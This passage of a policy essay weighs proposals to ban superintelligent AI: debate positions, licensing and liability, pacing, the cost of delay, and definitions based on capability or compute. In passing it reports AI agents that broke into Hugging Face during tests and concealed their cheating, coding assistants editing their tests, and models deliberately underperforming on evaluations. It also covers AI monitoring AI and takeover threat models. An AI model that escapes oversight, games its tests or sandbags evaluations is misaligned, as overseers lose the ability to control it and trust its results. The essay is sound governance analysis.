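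Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor on the same panel, disagreed with both men, noting that other industries routinely sell technology with warranties and compliance statements. Such guarantees work well when the maker can predict what the product will do. A drug trial tests the same drug that patients will later take, whereas tests on today's models only cover systems weaker than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which Tyson discussed with Hinton as the "Volkswagen Effect."

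Intervening "before release" may also be too late. At both OpenAI and the institute, the agents did their damage during tests, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered those tests.

Amodei is more hopeful about what developers can learn from today's models. In his view, slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. People who want to slow down and people who want to stop probably disagree mainly about how much today's models can teach us about superintelligence. The extra time would be much less valuable if the worst failures appear only in more capable models, and the only sure way to find out whether they do is to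 build one.

### Permanent and worldwide

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the dangers that people associate with AI, such as economic upheaval, war, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states. They make an exception for AI capable enough to take power from people permanently. It might kill everybody to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

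At the debate, Soares argued that handing weapons to AI is not the main danger, because nobody gave weapons to humans either. He said that 10,000 people put naked in the savanna would work their way up to nuclear weapons. Companies are trying to automate that ability and run it on machines that think much faster than brains. If such machines have goals that nobody intended, they will transform the world to suit those goals, and people will die because the machines are indifferent to them.

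Schmidt complained of "an enormous number of assumptions" in this story, and he has a point. For the story to come true, the AI has to keep pursuing goals that nobody gave it, and those goals have to leave no room for humanity. It also has to act outside the data centre and defeat people who try to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that AI agents can pursue unwanted goals outside their test environment. Soares supports the other assumptions with an analogy to human history and some plausible reasoning, but no observations.

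People who expect AI to change the world gradually raise a different objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues added that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's abilities. They therefore want to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

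Their argument works well for AI that people choose to adopt. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, however clever the software. But an attacker doesn't need an organisation's consent, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. Slow institutions might still offer some protection, since a hostile AI would need factories, laboratories and electricity, most of which people now run. Resilience is a good answer to everything on the list of survivable dangers. It would also help against a moderately capable rogue AI, but nobody knows whether it would help against a superintelligence.

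This claim has less direct evidence than the others behind the ban, which is partly why surveyed researchers give such different estimates of the chance of extinction. Better evidence may be hard to get, because an experiment that fully confirmed the claim would kill everyone.

### Stopping alone

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are guesses, and faster research inside the leading companies may have changed them.

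The same problem exists between companies. Soares described people at the laboratories who think there's a good chance AI kills everybody, "but I gotta do it because I'm better than the next guy". Maybe one of them is right, he said, but probably two of them aren't. Amodei's September plan fits this pattern. The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. That may make Anthropic more careful but doesn't require it to fall behind. Limits on the speed of progress would come later, with other companies and with help from governments, because some of the necessary agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

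A company with a six-month lead could still spend it on safety work just before building a dangerous system, but only once. Amodei also thinks a leading company can shame or tempt its rivals into copying good practices. When new recruits choose Anthropic for a particular practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. So a company that stops alone can help for a short time, but it can't sustain the halt of years or decades that the treaty's supporters want.

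### Schmidt, Rush and LeCun

Schmidt thinks people could contain superintelligence even by his own, very demanding definition. At the debate he said there was "plenty of evidence" for this but gave none, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be before superintelligence exists. He expects people to use AI to control AI. Developers already do this to some extent, often by having one model monitor another, and it may be the only approach fast enough to keep up. But the monitoring model needs something to monitor, so the weakening that Taylor and colleagues found is a problem for Schmidt's plan.

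Schmidt also said that models do not set their own objectives. If a coding assistant cheats on its tests, he said, you should tell it to do all the steps, and then it will. Soares replied, "Sometimes." Schmidt said, "It will, trust me." Soares's answer fits the incidents of the following months better.

Schmidt, who did not oppose regulation, named recursive self-improvement as the point at which humanity would have to decide what to allow, and predicted that serious regulation would arrive by then. Six months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If he is right, the world has reached that point without the regulation Schmidt predicted. Governments may be too slow to regulate in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking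 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that they should not wait for "another warning shot".

Schmidt's patience has some merit, however. A law written in 2023 would have been designed for chatbots, and lawmakers now know much more about how agents fail. Waiting for information made sense then, but it makes less sense if the next development to wait for is full recursive self-improvement.

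Rush's objection was about agency, which she saw as persistent behaviour in pursuit of goals that a system sets for itself. She saw no sign of it in current models and did not expect it to appear just because companies trained bigger networks on more data. She thought engineers would have to add parts that let a model remember things and take actions. Because AI is all mathematics underneath, she struggled to imagine it becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term. Another panellist replied that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, but "that doesn't mean that tigers are fake".

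Rush may well be right about what training alone can do. But companies have a strong incentive to add memory and the ability to act, because these make a model far more useful, and they now sell such agents to the public. Rush expected that by 2030 users might be able to give a model an objective instead of a question. By late 2026, they could already do so for many kinds of office work. Whether the Hugging Face agents had goals in Rush's sense is partly a matter of definition, but they kept doing something nobody had asked for, which is the behaviour Soares worries about.

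LeCun, the Turing Award winner who considers the recent incidents mostly engineering failures, has a more developed alternative. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and scores them against objectives that its designers build in and training cannot change. If human-level intelligence requires a design like this, companies scaling up language models may be further from superintelligence than they think, and a more controllable kind of AI may be available.

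Somebody still has to write the objectives in LeCun's design. A coding assistant that edits its tests is also pursuing an objective, one its developers got slightly wrong. A permanent mistake in a superintelligence's objectives would be worse than one in a coding assistant's. The incidents may be engineering failures, but so is a bridge collapse, and it still matters whether engineers know how to build the next bridge safely. LeCun's design remains a proposal. His view may also be compatible with Soares's ban, which might not cover a different design that people understood.

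### Licences, lawsuits and slowing down

Under a licensing law, a company would need a regulator's permission before building or releasing an advanced model, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airliner carries passengers. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. An aviation authority can demand evidence that a wing will hold, since engineers know how to produce it. A strict regulator would have to refuse every application for superintelligence today, so the licensing law would amount to a ban that ends when somebody proves a system safe.

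A regulator can give in to pressure. Companies would lobby, and officials who see a rival country catching up might accept weak evidence of safety. A ban that only a new treaty or a formal decision could lift would better withstand this pressure. However, licensing also covers dangerous systems that fall short of superintelligence and lets the regulator judge each one on its merits, so a country could sensibly have both.

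Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without requiring a regulator to understand the technology in advance. It may work quite well for ordinary harms. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops having much effect once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Schmidt remarked that "shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead", so investors already have a reason to be careful. But that reason is the same whether a catastrophe would kill only them or eight billion people, and if they expect a rival to build superintelligent AI anyway, they can't expect their own caution to save them.

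Sweeney's experience suggests that even ordinary enforcement can fail. In 2014 she was chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and she says its staff knew how to police shops and offices but not the internet. After people discovered that Facebook was showing housing advertisements in a discriminatory way, the company promised to fix the problem. A few months later, her students found that the fix had made it worse.

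The US government has chosen a looser approach than any of these. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Anyone who accepts even half of Scher and colleagues' argument would find this inadequate, because it leaves each company to decide how careful to be while it competes with the others.

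Amodei's "pacing" is the most serious alternative to a ban. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that it is. His plan starts with evaluators inside every leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says that Anthropic has already taken some first steps towards these rules.

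He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that this leaves too much to Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Such a company could have sincere fears and still design rules that suit it. The promise to stop has a similar weakness, because the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose by doing so.

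In practice, pacing and prohibition overlap more than their supporters admit. If recursive self-improvement is the most likely route to superintelligence, a law that prevented it might delay superintelligence for a long time. It would need much of the same monitoring as a ban, and would also fail if one capable country did not join. The main difference is how long the restriction would last. Amodei talks about an extra year or two, while Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait for decades.

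### What waiting costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty has drawbacks. Countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might learn secrets. The treaty could also give authoritarian governments some new opportunities, though the researchers think the present course gives them more. The greatest harm could be the deaths of people waiting for cures that superintelligence might have found.

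About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.1 billion. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would have saved them all. A delay of one year then costs 60 million lives, which is about 0.75% of everyone alive. If building superintelligence now carries some risk of killing everybody, each percentage point of that risk represents 81 million expected deaths. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because people who die during the year can't die again in the catastrophe. If the remaining risk is 10%, the delay breaks even at about 0.67 points.)

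The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how long it is worth waiting, even if the delay removes the risk completely.

| Risk of extinction if built now | Expected deaths | Years of delay that cost as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 million | 1.4 |
| 5% | 405 million | 6.8 |
| 10% | 810 million | 13.5 |
| 25% | 2 billion | 34 |

The last two rows are relevant to Amodei, since Scher and colleagues quote his earlier estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. If every such catastrophe killed everybody, that estimate would justify a delay of one to three decades, provided that the delay solved the problem and nothing less would. He proposes much less because he thinks a year or two would remove a large part of the risk.

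How fast the risk falls matters as much as how high it is. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, and waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. If safety research halves the remaining risk every year, the best delay is three years. If it removes a fifth each year, the best delay is five years. If it removes only a twentieth, the first year cuts the risk by just half a point, so there is no reason to wait.

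The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence, reaches similar results with a more careful model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a risky operation and will die without it. He estimates that going without superintelligence means 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year.

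He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everybody as healthy as they were at 20, the remaining life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, because only around 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year. If the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

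The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never building superintelligence, but it could also be built later. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years, and longer if the starting risk is high. The best delay is shortest when safety research goes either very quickly or very slowly, as in the simple calculation. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to build superintelligence. He generally favors moving fast until AGI is within reach and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

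This is a serious challenge to a ban with no end date, such as the one Tyson described. It's less of a challenge to the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets conditions for lifting the ban. But requiring broad consensus could keep the ban in place long after another year of waiting stopped being worth 60 million lives.

But both calculations count only people alive today. When Bostrom posted the paper on an internet forum, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He had originally planned to analyse the point of view of future generations too. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and his earlier work had shown that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they lower the risk. Anyone who cares much about people not yet born should therefore accept a longer wait than the table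 suggests.

The calculations also treat a death as equally bad whether it comes from illness or from a decision by a few companies. Bostrom's patient, by contrast, can refuse the operation. Averaging over everyone alive hides a conflict between young people, who might expect 60 more years and so have more to lose from a failed launch, and people with a terminal illness, who may reasonably want to hurry.

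Finally, the calculation assumes that superintelligence would save everyone and that nothing else would save anyone, which strongly favors building it. The ban that Tyson and Soares describe would still allow medical AI such as AlphaFold. If ordinary AI and medicine could prevent a third of all deaths, a year without superintelligence would result in 40 million deaths, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.5 percentage points. Scher and colleagues would restrict much more AI research than Tyson and Soares would, so their ban would probably also give up some of those cures.

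## Can the banned branch be defined by what the AI can do?

How many cures a ban would cost depends on where its drafters draw the line. Tyson and Soares would keep AlphaFold legal, but neither has put the line into words that a court could apply. Those words would have to pass at least four tests:

1. Inspectors can tell that somebody is about to cross the line before any harm occurs.
2. The line separates the AI that the treaty forbids from the AI that it permits.
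3. It still works when developers change their methods.
4. Nobody can evade it by renaming a system or dividing it into parts.

A speed limit does well on all four criteria. A camera can measure a car's speed before the car hits anyone, the limit applies to electric and petrol cars alike, and drivers can't avoid it by calling their car something else.

Superintelligence is harder to single out for a ban than Tyson's word "branch" suggests. A law can ban the smallpox virus by naming it because the virus is a separate thing, but superintelligence has no separate laboratories or tools. The same model can draft a contract and attack a network, and the company that trained it will use the same chips and much the same staff to build a successor that is better at both. If superintelligence comes this way, it will be a later version of something people already use at work. A ban therefore has to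 specify a level of ability, or a mixture of abilities, within one line of products.

The word "superintelligence" doesn't identify what a treaty should ban either. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". If the new name caught on, a treaty against "superintelligence" with no definition would cover either all AI, including spam filters, or nothing. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that such labels misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking, which is a good reason to define the banned technology by its abilities.

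### Better than which people?

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives the definition closest to Soares's, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No model on sale in December 2026 comes near this, since the best ones still fail at much of Epoch AI's ordinary office work. The definition excludes chatbots and AlphaFold. It doesn't depend on any particular method, and developers couldn't avoid it by using a new name.

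But this definition would take effect only after the system existed, because examiners would first have to establish that it beat everybody at nearly everything. If Soares is right, that is too late. The definition would also miss a system that outdid every hacker, virologist and general but was a mediocre novelist and a poor teacher. Such a system might do everything Soares fears while falling well short of "essentially all" tasks.

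Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Congressman Greg Casar of Texas set a much lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill from 3 September 2026. They would ban any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to have them. Because matching humans is enough, the ban would cover AGI. A system would also need these abilities only across a broad range of tasks, which is considerably fewer than essentially all of them.

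Sanders's office used different wording in its own statement that day. It described systems that "surpass human intelligence" or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. When the two men unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition no longer included "match". The bill covered a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

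That change may decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are legal. But none of these wordings specifies which humans to compare the models with. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level", and that AI will be far above people at some things while it is still below them at others. The models on sale are already better than an average adult at programming, translation, mathematics and many other things, but they fall short of the best specialists on important parts of most jobs. A prosecutor would have a decent case under the early September wording and a weaker one under the later version, but a good defence lawyer could contest either.

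Any such definition has to account for how broad an AI's abilities are. In a House of Lords speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko explained a Google DeepMind scale that grades narrow and general AI separately. Its five levels run from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone. AlphaFold is already at the top of the narrow scale, and Tarassenko called it a narrow superintelligence. A law that banned any AI better than all humans at its task would therefore ban AlphaFold, which Soares wants to keep. Tarassenko put general AI at the lowest level when he spoke early in 2026. Models that can complete programming work that takes a skilled person a day surely belong higher, so a regulator using such a scale would have to regrade often.

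### AI that could overthrow a government

Other definitions concern what a system could do to people. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Sanders and Casar include a similar clause alongside the one on performance. It covers AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

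The British version comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026.

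These definitions directly address the harm people fear. They would cover the AI that is highly capable at hacking and virology but weak elsewhere, and they would still apply if developers changed how they build AI. But inspectors could hardly apply them in time, because the only conclusive test of whether an AI could destroy humanity is to let it try. How dangerous an AI is also depends on the world around it. A model that is harmless to a country with well-defended networks might be deadly to one without them, so a system could become illegal because a government had neglected its own defences.

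The draft by Scher and colleagues treats unauthorised development beyond its limits on training as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer says about it, so nobody has to prove that a particular model could kill everyone. The ban therefore depends on those limits, which mostly concern computing power, and very little on how superintelligence is defined.

Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI itself may be too broad, because it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad on purpose, because a treaty against machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence. Drafters will keep facing this trade-off, since wording broad enough to cover future methods tends to cover harmless software too.

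No model on sale could destroy humanity, so none falls under the draft treaty's definition. The British bill is less clear, because "circumvent" sets a low bar and the bill's list includes the police. An agent that could break into a police database and delete evidence would circumvent the police, and a court would have to decide whether the damage to national security was serious. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, but the bill's definition mentions none of these abilities.

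Sobel's other proposal, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system must be able to do all three to qualify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped oversight but did not upend international stability, and no model on sale seems able to do all three. Vague wording does less harm here than in a ban, because a minister would use the power when something was already visibly going wrong.

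### Precursors

To allow earlier action, both national bills also restrict precursors, meaning abilities or activities short of superintelligence that lead towards it. Roll Call reports that the American bill would ban AI that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Evaluators can test for these abilities now, which is much better than waiting until an AI can topple governments.

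Existing AI already has some of the listed abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Models on sale sometimes lie to their users, and poker programs bluff. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably has something narrower in mind, but the list as Roll Call gives it would cover most of what the leading companies sell.

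ControlAI's more detailed bill names four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. The bill makes it an offence to work to improve such a skill materially, but not merely to have an AI with that skill. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would call it a meaningful increase.

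The bill would hold these skills roughly where they stood when it came into force. Companies could probably go on selling today's models. A successor that was better at programming would probably also be better at hacking, and the bill requires developers to manage such spillovers. If the model's hacking ability improved anyway, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, though a developer who had taken reasonable care might still avoid conviction. This comes close to banning better general-purpose models, even those that fall far short of the bill's definition of superintelligence.

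Some of the skills are also used well outside the AI companies. Trading programs, for example, already direct money without a person approving each deal. A firm that upgraded one might be improving a precursor skill, an offense with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The firm would probably win in court, because a skill counts only if progress in it is a sign that superintelligence is near, but it would want to settle the question without a trial.

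### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers arise where three properties meet. His definitions come with examples:

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it.
- **Generality** is strong if a system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 has it and AlphaFold doesn't.
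- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at what it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold has it, as does OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4 doesn't.

Put simply, his idea is to forbid the combination of all three properties and allow any two, but the rules he proposes are more graduated. A developer would have to register a system strong in two properties before training it, and would need independent audits and a safety case before releasing it. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. A system strong in all three would need a government's approval before training, and later a kill switch that nobody could remove. Its makers would have to pay for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault. The only outright ban is on models above a cap on computing power.

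Aguirre made the best-known attempt to define the dangerous kind of AI by its abilities, but he doesn't base his ban on them. This is because he thinks a prohibition needs definitions as crisp as possible, whereas regulators can manage grey areas, and he concedes that people will never all agree on whether AGI exists.

It works better than the others for sorting systems, though. It gives a reason why self-driving cars and AlphaFold are less worrying, whereas a treaty might simply list them as exceptions. Examiners can also check for three properties more easily than they can check whether a machine could destroy humanity. A 2025 Senate bill combined similar elements: long autonomous operation, human-level ability across most domains, and the potential to self-modify to escape control. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme to assess such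 systems rather than ban them.

This definition is weak because the three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, are hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. By his examples, o3 was already both general and intelligent in March 2025. Its successors are stronger, and companies sell them as agents, so the leading models of December 2026 seem to have all three properties. If so, they would need an approval that no government has given.

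Aguirre also favours building large systems out of narrower parts that people can monitor, so that only the whole system is both general and highly capable. That may well be safer, but an inspector who examined each part separately would find little to regulate, so the law would have to apply to the whole system.

| Definition | Visible before harm? | Spares harmless AI? | Survives new methods? | Hard to evade? | Covers models on sale? |
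|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Only once the system exists | Yes, but misses lopsided systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| US bill, performance | Partly | Depends which humans count | Yes | Mostly | Arguably |
| US bill, disempowerment | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US bill, precursors | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | Probably |
| UK bill, main definition | Hardly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
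| UK bill, precursor skills | Mostly | No | Ministers can add skills | Mostly | Restricts improving them |
| UK kill switch amendment | Only in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Hardly, so they add a presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aguirre's three properties | Partly | Fairly well | Yes | Only if applied to whole systems | Yes, but for approval |

### An AI scientist that looks for drugs

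Suppose a company builds an AI scientist to discover drugs. The AI reads the literature, chooses a protein to target, designs molecules, and has robots make and test them. It then uses the results to retrain the model that predicts which molecules will work. It does all this better than any chemist. A manager looks at its spending once a month.

The Statement on Superintelligence would allow the company's drug-designing AI scientist, because it can't outperform everyone at essentially everything. The American bill is harder to satisfy. Chemistry, biology, statistics and programming might amount to a "broad range of domains", and if the company built the system on a general-purpose model, somebody could easily modify it to do many other things. Even if its performance were within the limits, it might still fail the test for precursors. To design a safe drug, it has to predict which molecules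 are poisonous, and a user who made it seek those molecules instead of avoiding them would have help with chemical weapons.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues wouldn't ban the AI scientist for its abilities, since the AI can't destroy humanity. But if the company exceeded the limits on training without permission, the treaty would treat the company as trying to build superintelligence, even if it only wanted to develop a cancer drug.

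The kill switch amendment and the main definition in ControlAI's bill wouldn't cover this AI scientist, but the bill's ban on automated AI research might. The ban applies to AI that does a substantial part of the work of improving AI systems, including by gathering data for that purpose, when no person approves each material stage in advance. This AI scientist chooses experiments partly to train its own predictor. The company could not defend itself by showing that it meant to cure people, or that the AI research was a sideline to its medical work. It could comply by having a chemist approve each stage in advance, which would slow the work down but seems a reasonable requirement.

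Aguirre's answer depends on how the company builds the system. A specialised one would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it would need registration, audits and a safety case. If a general-purpose model did the planning, the system would also be strong in generality and would need approval before training. A tool like AlphaFold, which only answers chemists' questions, would face no requirements before training. He would put some dangerous specialities, such as expert virology, in a higher tier regardless. Aguirre's approach seems the most sensible, because the rules get stricter as the system becomes able to do more than find drugs. The general-purpose version might find drugs sooner, though, and he accepts that some cures would take longer.

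### What a test can prove

All of these definitions require someone to measure what a system can do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 1% of attempts. Examiners who give it 100 independent tries will see no success 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and might conclude that it can't carry out the attack. A criminal who gives it 1,000 tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

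People also make models more capable after release. Aguirre describes how extra software, such as web search tools or a second copy of the model that checks the first one's work, can greatly increase what a system does. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular tools on a particular date. The American bill sensibly responds to this by referring to systems that somebody can "easily" modify, though examiners would have to guess which modifications other people will find easy.

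The calculation above assumes that the model is trying to do well. Companies usually train their models to score well on benchmarks, but under a capability ban a high score could get a product shut down, so they would have a reason to want a low one. The model might also do badly on purpose. ControlAI's bill addresses the company's incentive by letting inspectors run secret tests. Inspectors can bar the company's staff from watching, except where they need technical help, and forbid the company to keep or copy the questions. This makes it harder to train a model to fail a particular test, but it doesn't stop a model from working out that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly.

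A low score on a capability test shouldn't be enough to make a model legal. A high score is much better evidence, so a law could prohibit any model that shows a banned ability and still require the others to meet further conditions. ControlAI's bill leans toward this approach, letting a minister set test thresholds that count as evidence but not as conclusive evidence. Aguirre would require developers to make the case that their systems are safe.

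### Vague laws

A supporter of the ban can fairly reply that the law is full of vague terms. Legislators banned dangerous driving without first listing every dangerous manoeuvre. Out-Law reports that British lawyers expect professionals' duty to use "reasonable skill and care" to evolve as professionals use more AI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with a regulatory regime to monitor and enforce the ban.

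The drafts already leave much of the detail for later. Under ControlAI's bill, the minister would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the risk, and review that reasoning at least every six months. Aguirre wants companies, non-profits and government agencies to define "weak", "narrow" and "passive" together. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body spell out which activities are dangerous.

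This is a good reply for national law, but it relies more on regulators than on courts. Courts clarify a term like "dangerous driving" by deciding many cases, usually after something has gone wrong. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no one alive to decide further cases. The penalties are also a problem. Cappelletti reports sentences of up to 20 years under the American bill, and the British one goes up to life. People who face such sentences have a strong claim to know in advance what is forbidden. ControlAI's bill partly addresses this by requiring a scheme that lets developers report accidents without fear of prosecution.

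Vague definitions do more damage in a treaty, because rival governments may not accept a common judge. If the US and China disagreed about whether a Chinese model exceeded human ability, each would be tempted to interpret the definition in its own favour, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues each could veto the technical body's decisions. A definition based on ability can state a treaty's purpose, and inspectors can use precursors to decide where to look more closely. But to draw the line between banned and permitted AI, rivals need something both can measure with the same result, which is why Aguirre falls back on computing power, as do Scher and colleagues.

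## Can it be defined by computing power or by the research behind it?

Nobody can measure what a model can do until it is built, but anyone with the plans can estimate beforehand how much computation its training will take. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and read 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). An inspector can also check the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran.

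Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the abilities of the finished model, and use compute only as a stand-in because there is no reliable way yet to measure those abilities. More compute usually produces a more capable model, but researchers keep getting more capability out of small amounts of it.

### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The treaty's technical body could halt it later if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 would be unrestricted and would not have to be reported. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together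 cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24.

These limits are so strict that they would have outlawed training DeepSeek-V3, its successor DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), none of which is close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because better methods will make later models of the same size more capable.

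By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP of training by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could also permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, so the company with the AI drug scientist could apply for an exemption.

Aguirre's cap in *Keep the Future Human* is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. He would also limit how fast anyone may run a model to 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. His cap can be higher because he would require approvals and impose strict liability below it. Even so, a thousandfold gap between proposals with much the same aim suggests that nobody knows where the danger starts.

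### How a limit wears out

To keep a given level of ability out of reach, the limit on training compute has to fall as fast as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues put the yearly drop in the compute needed for that ability at a factor of 3, so a limit that starts at 10^24 has to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If the factor is 6, the limit has to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 over the same period, which is below the threshold where monitoring starts. Unless somebody had lowered both the limit and the threshold by then, a developer could legally and secretly train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned.

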